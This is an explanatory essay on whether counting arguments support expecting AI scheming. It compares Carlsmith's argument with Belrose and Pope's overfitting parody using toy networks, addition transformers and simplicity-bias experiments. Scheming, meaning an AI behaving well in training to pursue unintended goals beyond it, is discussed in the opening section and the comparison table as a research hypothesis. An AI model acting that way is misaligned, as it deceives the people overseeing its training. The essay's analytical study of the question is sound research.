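# Counting Functions or Measuring Parameters: The Overfitting Analogy and the Case for Scheming

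## Functions, parameters and two meanings of "most"

The overfitting analogy is an argument about whether advanced AI systems are likely to scheme, that is, to behave well in training as a means to goals that their trainers did not intend and that reach beyond training. Carlsmith (2023) examined at length, in *Scheming AIs*, a common reason for expecting this, which is that far more goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well for the intended reasons. Belrose and Pope (2024) replied, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would show that neural networks nearly always fail on new data, which is false. The dispute depends on what "most" means. Most of the functions that fit a network's training data do badly on new data. But if we weigh each function by the share of the network's possible parameter settings that produce it, a network that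 fits its training data will probably do well on new data too, as networks usually do in practice. So if the case for scheming depends on counting possibilities one by one, it may be wrong in the same way.

### Training, fitting and overfitting

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog", through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple cut-offs. The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic are its parameters, or weights, and large networks have billions of them. The parameters start at random values. A procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then repeatedly takes a few examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the network's error on them, and makes that change.

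The examples that SGD works through are the training set. Researchers keep back other examples, the test set, and try the finished network on them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn 2026) gives the standard formal version, which assumes that all examples come independently from one source. A classifier's empirical error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong, and researchers estimate this from its error on the test set. A network generalizes if it does well on new data of the same kind. It overfits if it fits the training data but does badly on new data. Some statisticians call it "benign overfitting" when a network fits every training example and still predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already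 implies bad predictions.

A trained network's input-output function is the complete table of the outputs it gives for every possible input. The table leaves out what happens inside the network, so two networks with quite different parameters can have the same function. With two inputs and one output, each 0 or 1, the table has four rows, and there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. With n such inputs, there are 2ⁿ rows and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables. A training set fixes some of the rows, and each way of filling in the rest gives a different function that fits the training data.

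Nearly all of these are useless. Suppose the answers are yes or no and the test set has 100 inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the test, all compatible with the training data, and on average they get half the answers right. The share that get 90 or more right is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. More generally, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* that with C possible labels and T test inputs, Cᵀ different sets of test answers are compatible with a perfect training score.

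Yet training usually produces a function that generalizes, a puzzle Joar Skalse sets out in *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. Popular networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. The same networks did well on new images when the labels were real. Networks like these can represent a great many worthless functions, so something other than limited flexibility must steer training away from them.

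Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data. It could come from the network's architecture, the distribution of its starting parameters, SGD, or some mixture of these.

### Counting functions and weighing parameters

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the source of this bias in the parameter-function map. This map takes each setting θ of the parameters to the function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings can give the same function. For example, if a unit only checks whether a weighted sum is above zero, doubling all the weights doesn't change its output.

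Because many parameter settings can produce the same function, "most networks that fit the data" is ambiguous. On the count reading, "most" means the larger number of distinct functions, each counted once. On the measure reading, it means the larger total weight under a stated probability distribution, usually over parameters. The same ambiguity arises in discussions of scheming, where Carlsmith writes of the comparative number "(and/or 'measure')" of schemer-like goals.

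A distribution over parameters induces a distribution over functions. The probability of a function f is the total probability of the settings that produce f:

P(f) = P̃({θ : f_θ = f})

where P̃ is the distribution over parameters. If there are finitely many settings, all equally likely, then P(f) is just the number of settings that give f divided by the number of settings there are. If the parameters vary continuously, the settings that give f fill a region of parameter space, and P(f) is the size of that region as weighted by P̃. When P̃ is the distribution that supplies the network's starting parameters, this share is the function's volume.

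P(S) is the total probability, before training, of all the functions that fit the training set S. Once the training data are taken into account, a function f that fits has probability P(f)/P(S), and a function that does not fit has probability zero. So if one fitting function was a thousand times as probable as another before the data came in, it still is afterwards. Mingard and colleagues describe this in their 2025 paper as the bias in the prior (the distribution before the data) carrying over to the posterior (the distribution after).

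Each reading corresponds to a random draw that someone could in principle carry out. For the count, the draw is from all the functions that fit the training set, each with equal probability. Mingard and colleagues include such an "unbiased learner" in their comparisons, and it does no better than chance on new inputs. For the measure, the draw is of all the network's parameters, repeated until the network fits the training set. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes experiments of this kind under the name Guess and Check. The computation required grows so fast with the number of training examples that the experiments it describes used at most 32.

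SGD doesn't draw functions or parameter settings at random; it moves from a starting point in small steps. To connect parameter volume to real training, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the settings with zero training error roughly evenly. That assumption has to be tested by experiment, because neither counting functions nor measuring parameter volume can settle it.

### A unit with 27 settings

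The difference between the readings is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out completely, such as a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Its three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b, can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings. We assume all 27 are equally likely.

When b is −1, the sum is above zero only if both inputs and both weights are 1. So one of the nine settings gives AND (output 1 only when both inputs are 1), and the other eight give "always 0". When b is 0, the four settings in which neither weight is 1 also give "always 0", because the sum never gets above zero. The other five give five different functions: OR, "copy x₁", "copy x₂", "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁". When b is 1, four settings give "always 1", and the other five each give a different function.

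"Always 0" has 12 settings, "always 1" has 4, and 11 other functions have one each, so the unit can produce 13 of the 16 possible functions. NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, is missing because the grid of allowed values is too coarse. The other two missing functions are XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its opposite. No choice of numbers can produce either of them. For XOR, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero, while b must be zero or less. Adding the first two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b above zero, and since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero. The unit would then output 1 for the input (1,1), where XOR outputs 0. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out the opposite function.

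Before any training, "always 0" is one of 13 functions on the count reading, but it has a probability of 12/27, or about 44%, on the measure reading.

Now suppose the training set has two inputs, (0,0) and (0,1), and both should give 0. The test set is (1,0) and (1,1). Four functions fit the training set, and 15 of the 27 settings produce one of them.

| Function | Output for (1,0) | Output for (1,1) | Settings | Chance by count | Chance by measure |
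|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1/4 | 12/15 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/15 |
| x₁ but not x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/15 |
| Copy x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/15 |

Someone who counts functions will say that the unit probably overfits, whichever function is the true one, because three of the four fitting functions get at least one test input wrong, while someone who weighs parameters will say that the unit probably computes "always 0". If the true function is "always 0", the chance of having exactly the right function is 12/15 when weighing parameters, compared with 1/4 when counting functions, and the expected share of correct test answers is 13/15 rather than 1/2.

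If the true function is AND, the chance of getting it falls from 1/4 by function count to 1/15 by parameter measure. The expected share of correct test answers is 1/2 either way, because "always 0" agrees with AND on one of the two test inputs. Under the parameter measure, this share is lowest, at 2/15, when the true function is "copy x₁", because "always 0" is then wrong on both test inputs.

The measure's expected score, averaged over the four possible truths, is (13/15 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 2/15)/4 = 1/2, the same as the score for drawing slips of paper. This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorems. Mingard and colleagues likewise point out that their strongly biased network and their unbiased learner do equally badly when averaged over all target functions. A lopsided measure helps only when the true function is among the ones it favours.

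Random settings of much larger networks also heavily favour simple functions, and Valle Pérez and colleagues think that real problems mostly have simple or at least structured answers. Together these would explain why networks generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation depends heavily on the second claim. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions, in the way that classical theory links a small, inflexible class of functions to a small gap between training error and true risk. Saying that the simple function is probably the right one assumes something substantial about the task. In the toy case, the assumption would be that "always 0" is more likely than AND to be the true function, and nothing about the unit itself supports that.

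### The grid of weights is also a choice

The choice to give the three parameters the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability was arbitrary. If b can also be −2 or 2, there are 45 settings, and NAND becomes possible. "Always 0" has 21 of these settings, so after the same two training examples its probability is 21/24, while the probability of AND falls to 1/24. If we instead remove b and draw w₁ and w₂ independently from a bell curve centred on zero, "always 0" has a probability of only 1/2 after the training examples, and AND is impossible.

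Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied units like this last one with any number n of inputs. They proved that the number of 1s in the unit's table is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, provided that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of weights unchanged. Only "always 0" has no 1s in its table, so it has all the probability of that count, whereas the probability of each count near the middle is divided among many functions. If b is put back in, the unit becomes more and more likely to give the same output for every input as the spread of b grows relative to that of the weights. In the limit, "always 0" and "always 1" have a probability of 1/2 each.

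"Always 0" stays ahead of the other fitting functions in all of these versions, so the direction of the preference seems more robust than its size. But it is easy to find a distribution that removes the preference. If, among the 27 settings, each of the 12 for "always 0" is one twelfth as likely as the setting for AND, and the relative weights of the others don't change, the four fitting functions have a probability of 1/4 each, just as in the count. Counting functions therefore amounts to choosing the measure that is uniform over functions.

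The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. It applies equally well to functions and to parameter settings but gives different answers, so it doesn't settle which to count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord's endpoints, a point along a radius or the chord's midpoint at random, so the question has no definite answer until the method of drawing is specified. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly argue that which functions count as simple depends on the language or set of parameters used to describe them, so that choice is already part of the inductive bias.

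With neural networks, unlike chords, engineers draw the starting parameters from a distribution they have written down. This is a reason to favor that measure over others, but the choice of distribution still matters. In 2025 experiments, Mingard and colleagues widened the distribution of starting weights in networks built from tanh units, a standard kind. The bias toward simple functions weakened, and the trained networks did significantly worse on simple tasks. The same widening had almost no effect on the bias in networks built from ReLU units, another standard kind.

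## Four-digit addition: what counting functions predicts

Belrose and Pope test the inference that one kind of outcome is more likely because there are more outcomes of that kind on a case where the answer is known. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they pair Carlsmith's argument for scheming with a parody about overfitting, then apply the parody to a small network that learned to add four-digit numbers.

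### Two arguments of the same form

In the argument for scheming, an "episode" is the stretch of activity over which training scores a system. A schemer's goals concern what happens after the episode ends.

| Step | Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to get high reward. | A network needs a fairly specific function to do well on new data. |
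| 2 | A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals that reach beyond the episode. | A network that overfits can do almost anything on new data. |
| 3 | So, in this sense, "more" schemers than non-schemers get high reward. | So, in this sense, "more" networks overfit than generalize. |
| 4 | So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. | So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a network that overfits. |

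Each row of the table pairs a step of the first argument with its counterpart in the parody. High reward corresponds to a perfect training score, and the many goals a schemer could have correspond to the many answers an overfitting network could give to new inputs. In both arguments, steps 1 and 2 are premises, step 3 compares two numbers, and step 4 makes a forecast from that comparison. If the parody's premises are true and its forecast is false, the mistake is in inferring step 4 from step 3, which both arguments do.

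Belrose and Pope call the parody's premises "stronger" than the original's but don't say why. The likely reason is that the parody's premises can be checked. The input-output functions on a finite set of inputs can be listed, so it is possible to calculate what share of them does well on new data. There is no such list of goals, and it isn't clear when two goals are different enough to count separately. The scheming argument's second premise also depends on how the system reasons, because almost any long-term goal leads to high reward only if the system sees good behaviour in training as a way to achieve that goal. The parody doesn't need this assumption, because a function that fits the training data does so regardless of its outputs on other inputs.

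Both conclusions contain the words "other things equal", so a defender could correctly say that other things are not equal in overfitting. But then we can't use the count to predict anything until somebody says what the other things are.

### Counting the functions that fit

The 10,000 whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 form 100,000,000 ordered pairs. Their sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. If a table lists one of these answers for each pair, there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible tables, a number with about 430 million digits. The 992 training problems fix 992 rows, leaving N = 99,999,008 free rows and 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit the training data.

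If we draw one of these functions uniformly at random, each free row holds a random answer, which is right with probability p = 1/19,999, or about 0.005%. On average, such a function gets about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million new problems right. Fewer than one function in 10^838 gets at least twice that many right, or 0.01% of the new problems.

Belrose and Pope wanted the share of these functions with more than 50% accuracy on new problems. The number was too small for their software: a Python library for high-precision arithmetic rounded it to zero, and WolframAlpha ran out of time. It is easy to bound by hand, however, with a standard method called a Chernoff bound. Let X be the number of new problems that a randomly chosen function gets right, and let s be any number above 1. Whenever X is at least N/2, s^X is at least s^(N/2), so the probability of this can't exceed the average of s^X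 divided by s^(N/2). Because the free rows are independent, that average is (1 − p + ps)^N, and therefore

P(X ≥ N/2) ≤ ((1 − p + ps)/√s)^N

The right-hand side is smallest at s = (1 − p)/p = 19,998, where it becomes

(2√(p(1 − p)))^N ≈ 0.01414^99,999,008 ≈ 10^(−185,000,000)

So the share is about 10 to the power of minus 185 million. This is formally an upper limit, but estimating the share directly changes the exponent by less than ten.

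If SGD drew functions in this way, nobody would ever see a network learn to add from 992 examples.

### What the network learned

The example comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), in which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues looked for a formula to forecast how a network's performance changes as its size, training data or computing budget grows. They chose addition because performance on it barely changes for a while and then improves suddenly. Their network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a single block of layers. They trained it from more than a thousand random starting points for each size of training set.

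They measured test cross-entropy, not accuracy. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct next symbol, here a digit of the sum. It is zero for a network that is always certain and right, and ln 10, or about 2.30, for one that spreads its guesses evenly over the ten digits. The code that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues published as *Code Release for "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (BNSL) paper* lists the averages:

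| Training problems | Mean test cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 160 | 2.14 |
| 480 | 2.03 |
| 608 | 1.71 |
| 736 | 0.97 |
| 928 | 0.56 |

The 992 in Belrose and Pope's example matches a separate experiment, in which Caballero and colleagues tracked test cross-entropy during training. That experiment has no accuracy figure either. Belrose and Pope write that "networks do generalize to the test set", which is less precise than it sounds. An average of 0.56 could come from a thousand mediocre networks, or from many good ones and some that learned almost nothing. Either way, it doesn't mean that the typical network could add reliably.

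Still, the average is enough to rule out a uniform draw. If the loss is averaged over the five digits of the answer, with a leading zero where needed, a loss of 0.56 per digit is about 2.8 for the whole sum, and e^−2.8 is about 0.06. By Jensen's inequality, an average probability is at least as high as the exponential of the average log probability, so the networks must have given the correct sum an average probability of at least about 6%. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit would be right 0.005% of the time, less than a thousandth as often.

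The count does better on the smaller training sets. A network that had learned only that every five-digit answer starts with 0 or 1 would score about 1.98, and with 480 training problems the average was still slightly worse than that. If these networks fitted their training problems, as a transformer of this size probably could, then they overfitted badly, as the parody predicts. But the parody makes almost exactly the same prediction for 928 problems, because the extra problems change the exponent by only about 830 out of 185 million. The real networks learned almost nothing about addition from 480 problems and a good deal from 928.

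*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports accuracy on a slightly easier task, three-digit addition. When small transformers wrote the answer in the usual order, their accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. Models that wrote the last digit first went from being unable to add to adding perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. The paper's explanation is that the reversed order lets the network add one column at a time with a carry, as people do on paper, whereas the first digit of an ordinary answer can depend on every digit of both numbers.

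Reversing the digits only relabels the answers. Every function in one format has exactly one counterpart in the other, with the same accuracy, so both formats have the same number of functions that fit the training data, and the same share of those functions generalize. Counting functions therefore can't explain why the reversed format was easier to learn.

### Bishop's polynomials

Researchers used to take this kind of reasoning seriously. Belrose and Pope trace it to the belief, common before deep learning became popular, that a model with more parameters than data points would inevitably overfit. Their example, from Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, fits polynomials to a handful of points. Once a polynomial's order (its highest power of x) is at least the number of points, infinitely many polynomials pass through all of them, and "almost all"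 are terrible away from the data.

Three points are enough to see why. Suppose the data are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the true relationship is the straight line y = x. For any number c, the cubic

y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

also passes through all three points, because the added term is zero at each of them. At x = 3 it predicts 3 + 6c, so c = 5 gives 33 where the right answer is 3. Only values of c close to zero predict well, and they are a tiny part of the possible range.

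None of this is wrong as a description of polynomials, but it doesn't follow that a flexible polynomial has to predict badly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, keeps the flexible polynomial and adds what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference among solutions that doesn't exclude any of them. In his example, training minimizes the error on the data plus a penalty

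Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The penalty on a coefficient grows with its power of x, so the polynomial uses high powers only where the data require them. If we apply this to the cubics above and give all coefficients the same penalty (γ = 1), the preferred cubic has c = −1/7 and predicts 2.14 at x = 3. With γ = 10, c is about −0.01 and the prediction is 2.94. The cubics that fit are the same in both cases.

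Wilson did this with a polynomial of order 150. It described both simple and complicated data with some structure reasonably well, although it was flexible enough to pass through every point of pure noise. In a second experiment, he compared ordinary polynomials of order 2 and order 15 with a penalized one of order 15, on three problems and with training sets of various sizes. The penalized polynomial always did at least as well as the others, and was competitive with the order-2 polynomial when there was little data and with the ordinary order-15 one when there was a lot.

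Wilson also disputes the argument in the third chapter of Bishop's book that the marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for choosing between models, favours polynomials of intermediate order. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training data under the model's prior. Wilson attributes Bishop's result to a bad prior, which gives every coefficient the same spread. High-order polynomials drawn from that prior are unlikely to produce realistic data. If the spread shrinks as the order rises, the criterion can favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high order.

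Wilson's polynomials show that a flexible model can predict well, but they don't show where a network's own bias comes from. Someone has to write the preference for simplicity into the polynomial's penalty, whereas nobody wrote a preference for correct addition into the transformer.

### Wider networks

According to Belrose and Pope, the parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can express more functions and most of the extra ones do badly on new data. But they say that wider networks, which have more units in each layer, usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse. A footnote limits this claim to networks that use the maximal update parametrization (µP), a rule for adjusting the spread of the starting weights and the size of the training steps to the network's width.

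Without that rule, "never" is too strong, and the source of the addition example contains a counterexample. Caballero and colleagues also fit their formula to earlier results for transformers trained to translate. As these transformers became wider, their test performance got worse for a while and then improved again, a pattern known as double descent. Wilson shows the same pattern in the image classifier ResNet-18 as he widens each of its layers.

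According to Wilson, test error tends to peak around the size at which a network can first fit its training set perfectly. Beyond that size, many parameter settings fit perfectly, so training error no longer distinguishes between them. As parameters are added, a growing share of the volume belongs to "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the error. These tend to be simpler and to generalize better. He writes that it is still an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward simple solutions. But if he is right about the volume, adding parameters can increase the number of bad functions while reducing their total weight.

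The width prediction is also a weaker test than the addition example. A function drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data would already do no better than chance on new problems, so a wider network could not do worse. Width affects the count only if we include just the functions that a particular network can produce.

### Functions that the network can produce

That restriction is also a problem for the addition calculation. The dimensions that Caballero and colleagues give imply that their transformer has roughly 200,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, these have at most about 10^1,900,000 different settings, so the network can compute at most that many functions. The calculation above counted about 10^430,000,000 tables. Nearly all of them are functions this network can't compute, so SGD can't select them.

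Belrose and Pope reject the possibility that networks generalize because they can't represent bad functions, pointing to networks that researchers deliberately trained to fail on new data. Those examples prove that networks can represent bad functions, but not that bad functions outnumber good ones.

Counting over a test set of only 100 new problems avoids most of this difficulty. Memorizing arbitrary answers to these and to the 992 training problems would take about 16,000 bits, which 200,000 parameters can very probably hold. If so, the network can combine a perfect training score with any of the 19,999^100 possible sets of test answers. By the same bound as before, the share of these sets with at least half the answers right is at most 0.01414^100, or about 10^−185. The exponent is a million times smaller than before, but nearly every set still has fewer than half the answers right. This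 counts each set of test answers once, however many of the network's functions produce it.

Whether we count whole tables or sets of test answers, a uniform draw gets about one new problem in 19,999 right. The trained networks did far better, so SGD does not sample uniformly from the functions that fit. Uniform sampling would make overfitting practically certain, so a single network that learns to add is enough to rule it out. Carlsmith, replying in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, accepts that his reasoning would have given overfitting significant weight, but thinks a "hefty" probability was reasonable before the evidence came in. That defends a looser argument, in which the count is one consideration among others.

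## Seven-bit Boolean networks: what measuring parameters predicts

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a network small enough to try measuring how much parameter space each possible table occupies. The network that learned to add has far too many possible tables for this. Their network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and passes them through two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units to a single output, also 0 or 1. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. With a constant term for every unit, the network has 2,001 parameters. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a table of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network can produce almost all of them, so the objection that it can't produce most of the counted functions doesn't apply here.

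### Ten billion random networks

In the main experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew all the network's parameters at random, without any training, and recorded which table the network computed. They did this 10 billion times with one distribution of parameters and 10 million times with each of several others. The share of draws that give a particular table estimates its probability, P(f).

If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Ten billion draws form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so the chance that even one pair matched would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. A single repeat would be enough to reject the uniform distribution, and in fact some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from the commonest to the rarest, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which frequency is inversely proportional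 to rank:

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(88.7 r)

Here r is the rank, and the factor ln 2¹²⁸ only makes the probabilities add up to about 1. On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, nearly 4 × 10³⁶ times the uniform value. The ten most common functions together account for about 3% of the probability, and the million most common for about 16%. Switching between bell curves and flat distributions of various widths barely changed the curve.

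Most of the curve is extrapolated. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion, so nearly 30 of those orders are unobserved. If the curve holds over the whole range, about one in every 18 billion billion functions accounts for half of the total probability.

### Scoring complexity

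The common functions were all simple. The standard theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the string x on a universal computer (one that can run any program). We can write a seven-bit function as a string by listing its 128 outputs in the numerical order of the inputs.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* uses monkeys at typewriters to explain the connection with probability. If a keyboard has M keys, a monkey types any given string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the string 0101… has a probability of about 1/M²¹, because an instruction to print "01" 500 times takes 21 characters.

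No general method can compute K. Any program that prints x gives an upper limit on K(x), but to show that no shorter program prints x, one would have to know whether each shorter program that is still running will ever stop, and no general method can decide that. K also depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant, which is negligible for very long strings but may not be for strings of 128 bits.

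Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used a computable stand-in based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The algorithm cuts the string into "words", starting a new word whenever it meets a pattern that has not occurred before. The score is 7 (log₂ 128) times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. The two constant strings score 7 by definition. The function that copies the last input has the string 0101…, which splits into three words (0, 1 and all the rest), so it scores 21. A typical random table has many more words and scores much higher.

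Every function with a high measured probability had a low Lempel-Ziv score. Valle Pérez and colleagues also scored functions by the size of a small logical formula for them, and by how often changing an input changes the output. On these scores too, more complex functions had lower probability.

Counting repeats doesn't help with larger networks, because 1,000 images have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible yes-or-no labellings. For a four-layer image network, Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used an approximation to calculate the probabilities of 250 randomly generated labellings. The more probable labellings were again simpler, which here means that fewer images were close to an input with a different label.

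### The simplicity-bias bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had studied rules of many kinds that turn inputs into outputs, from the folding of RNA to a model of financial trading. They asked how likely a random input is to give a particular output. For a neural network, the "input" to the rule is a setting of the parameters and the "output" is a whole function f. Their bound is then

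P(f) ≤ 2^−(aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is in practice the computable score. The number a determines how quickly the ceiling on P(f) falls as complexity rises. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the ceiling. The number b moves the whole ceiling up or down. Both depend on the network and on the way of scoring complexity, but not on f. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing log₂ of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity that any output has, and they take b to be about 0 unless there are data to fit it. With these values, the ceiling for the most complex seven-bit function is 2⁻¹²⁸, the same as the uniform value.

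The proof builds a description of f from a set of instructions and a code word. The instructions explain how to run through all the parameter settings and list the functions they produce, with their probabilities. The code word then picks f out of the list. A standard code that gives probable functions short code words needs about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits for this. K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, so it can't be greater than −log₂ P(f) plus the length of the instructions. It follows that P(f) is at most 2^−K(f) times a constant that depends on the instructions, so a function with no short description can't be common.

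For this to be useful, the instructions must be much shorter than the description of a typical function. For a neural network, they are to fill in the parameters and compute the output for every input. Their length grows only slowly with the number of input bits n, while a typical function's table needs 2ⁿ bits. Dingle and colleagues also require many more parameter settings than functions, a large number of functions, and a nonlinear rule. Finally, the rule must not mainly produce strings like the digits of π, in which a compression program finds no pattern although a short program can print them.

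To show what happens when the rule is complex, Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 grid of randomly chosen 1s and −1s and kept only the signs of the results. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the others. Describing the grid takes 1,024 bits and writing down any output takes only 32, so the argument about short descriptions fails.

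The bound doesn't strictly apply to the seven-bit network either, because a function's full table takes only 128 bits, and instructions for running through all the settings of a neural network are probably longer than that. Mingard and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that theory does not fully explain why the bound works so well for small systems. They add that the bound implies only that any bias should be towards simplicity, and doesn't explain why networks are biased at all. So the evidence for the seven-bit network is the sampling itself, and the bound is mainly a reason to expect something similar elsewhere.

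*Solomonoff induction* (2026) disputes the more ambitious claim that the network's distribution approximates a universal standard of simplicity. Every method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every method has a simplicity bias in some sense. This is a good objection to the idea that networks implement the one correct form of Occam's razor. But the measured correlation still isn't trivial, because Lempel-Ziv compression dates from the 1970s and has nothing to do with neural networks, and the random grid shows that a strong bias can be unrelated to Lempel-Ziv compressibility.

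### Simple functions can be rare

The bound is an upper bound on probability, so it rules out common complex functions but not rare simple ones. A simple function may even be impossible, as XOR was for the unit with 27 settings. For a universal computer there is also a lower bound, which is the probability of typing a string's shortest program at random. But a neural network can't run arbitrary programs, so a short program for a function doesn't guarantee that many parameter settings produce it. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, systems with this kind of bias typically have many simple but improbable outputs.

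Together, though, functions far below their ceilings can't have much probability. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* derives a relation in which outputs further below the ceiling come from simpler inputs, and most inputs are complex. A random parameter setting will therefore probably give a function close to its ceiling, even though many functions are far below theirs. But one can't infer that a network favours a particular function just because it is easy to describe.

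### Why simple functions take up more room

To compute a given seven-bit function, a network's parameters must meet 128 conditions, one for each input. The final sum must be above zero where the function is 1, and zero or below where it is 0. For a simple function, a few of these conditions often imply all the others.

A single unit has seven inputs, no constant term, and weights drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. It computes "always 0" if all seven weights are negative. This is the only condition, and it has probability 1/2⁷, or 1/128. Another function is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and the other inputs are 0. For the unit to compute it, w₁ must be positive and the other six weights negative, which also has probability 1/128. But w₁ must also be smaller in size than each of the other six, so that switching on any other input brings the sum below zero. The probability that w₁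 is the smallest in size is 1/7, so this function has probability 1/896. Mingard and colleagues found in 2019 that complex functions typically need more conditions than simple ones, and they argue that more conditions leave a smaller volume of parameter space.

In the larger network, a simple function can leave nearly all the parameters free to vary. For example, if the output unit's constant term is negative enough to outweigh any input from the previous layer, the output is always 0, and the other 2,000 parameters can vary within wide limits.

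The same 2019 paper extends its proof that a single unit favours functions with nearly constant output to networks with many layers. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, adding a ReLU layer never makes the outputs more evenly balanced on average, and usually makes them less balanced. If the constant terms are small but not zero, the proof covers only networks with enough layers. In very deep networks, "always 0" and "always 1" have nearly all the probability. Mingard and colleagues found one exception, a single unit with no constant term and inputs of −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1. Flipping the sign of every input then flips the sign of the sum, so exactly half of the outputs are 1. Adding layers brings back the bias towards constant output.

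A network that always gives the same answer can't tell frogs from ships, so it matters whether the simplicity bias is more than a bias towards constant output. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this with target functions that had equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Networks still made more mistakes on the more complex targets, so they must also have been sensitive to some other kind of regularity.

### From volume to test error

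These probabilities lead to a forecast about new inputs. Suppose we train on a randomly chosen half of the 128 inputs and test on the other half. Assume for now that training amounts to a random draw from all the parameter settings that fit. A function that differs from the target f* on k inputs fits the training set only if all k are in the test half, which has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. The target itself always fits, so the functions that fit have a total probability of at least P(f*). Averaged over the possible training sets, the chance of drawing a network with k or more test errors is therefore at most

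2⁻ᵏ/P(f*)

If the target is the most common function, which has probability 1/89, the formula gives about 1% for k = 13. So the network gets at least 52 of the 64 test inputs right about 99% of the time. For a target a thousand times less probable, the same guarantee allows about ten more errors. If every function had probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the formula would give a number far above 1 for every possible k, so it would guarantee nothing. This is correct, because a uniform draw gets 32 test inputs wrong on average.

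The probability of the target also limits how long it takes to find a network that fits the training data by random guessing. Pakman and colleagues note that a simple target may need only a few tries. With P(f*) = 1/89, guessing takes at most 89 draws on average, however large the training set is. If all functions were equally likely, fitting 64 examples would take about 2⁶⁴ draws.

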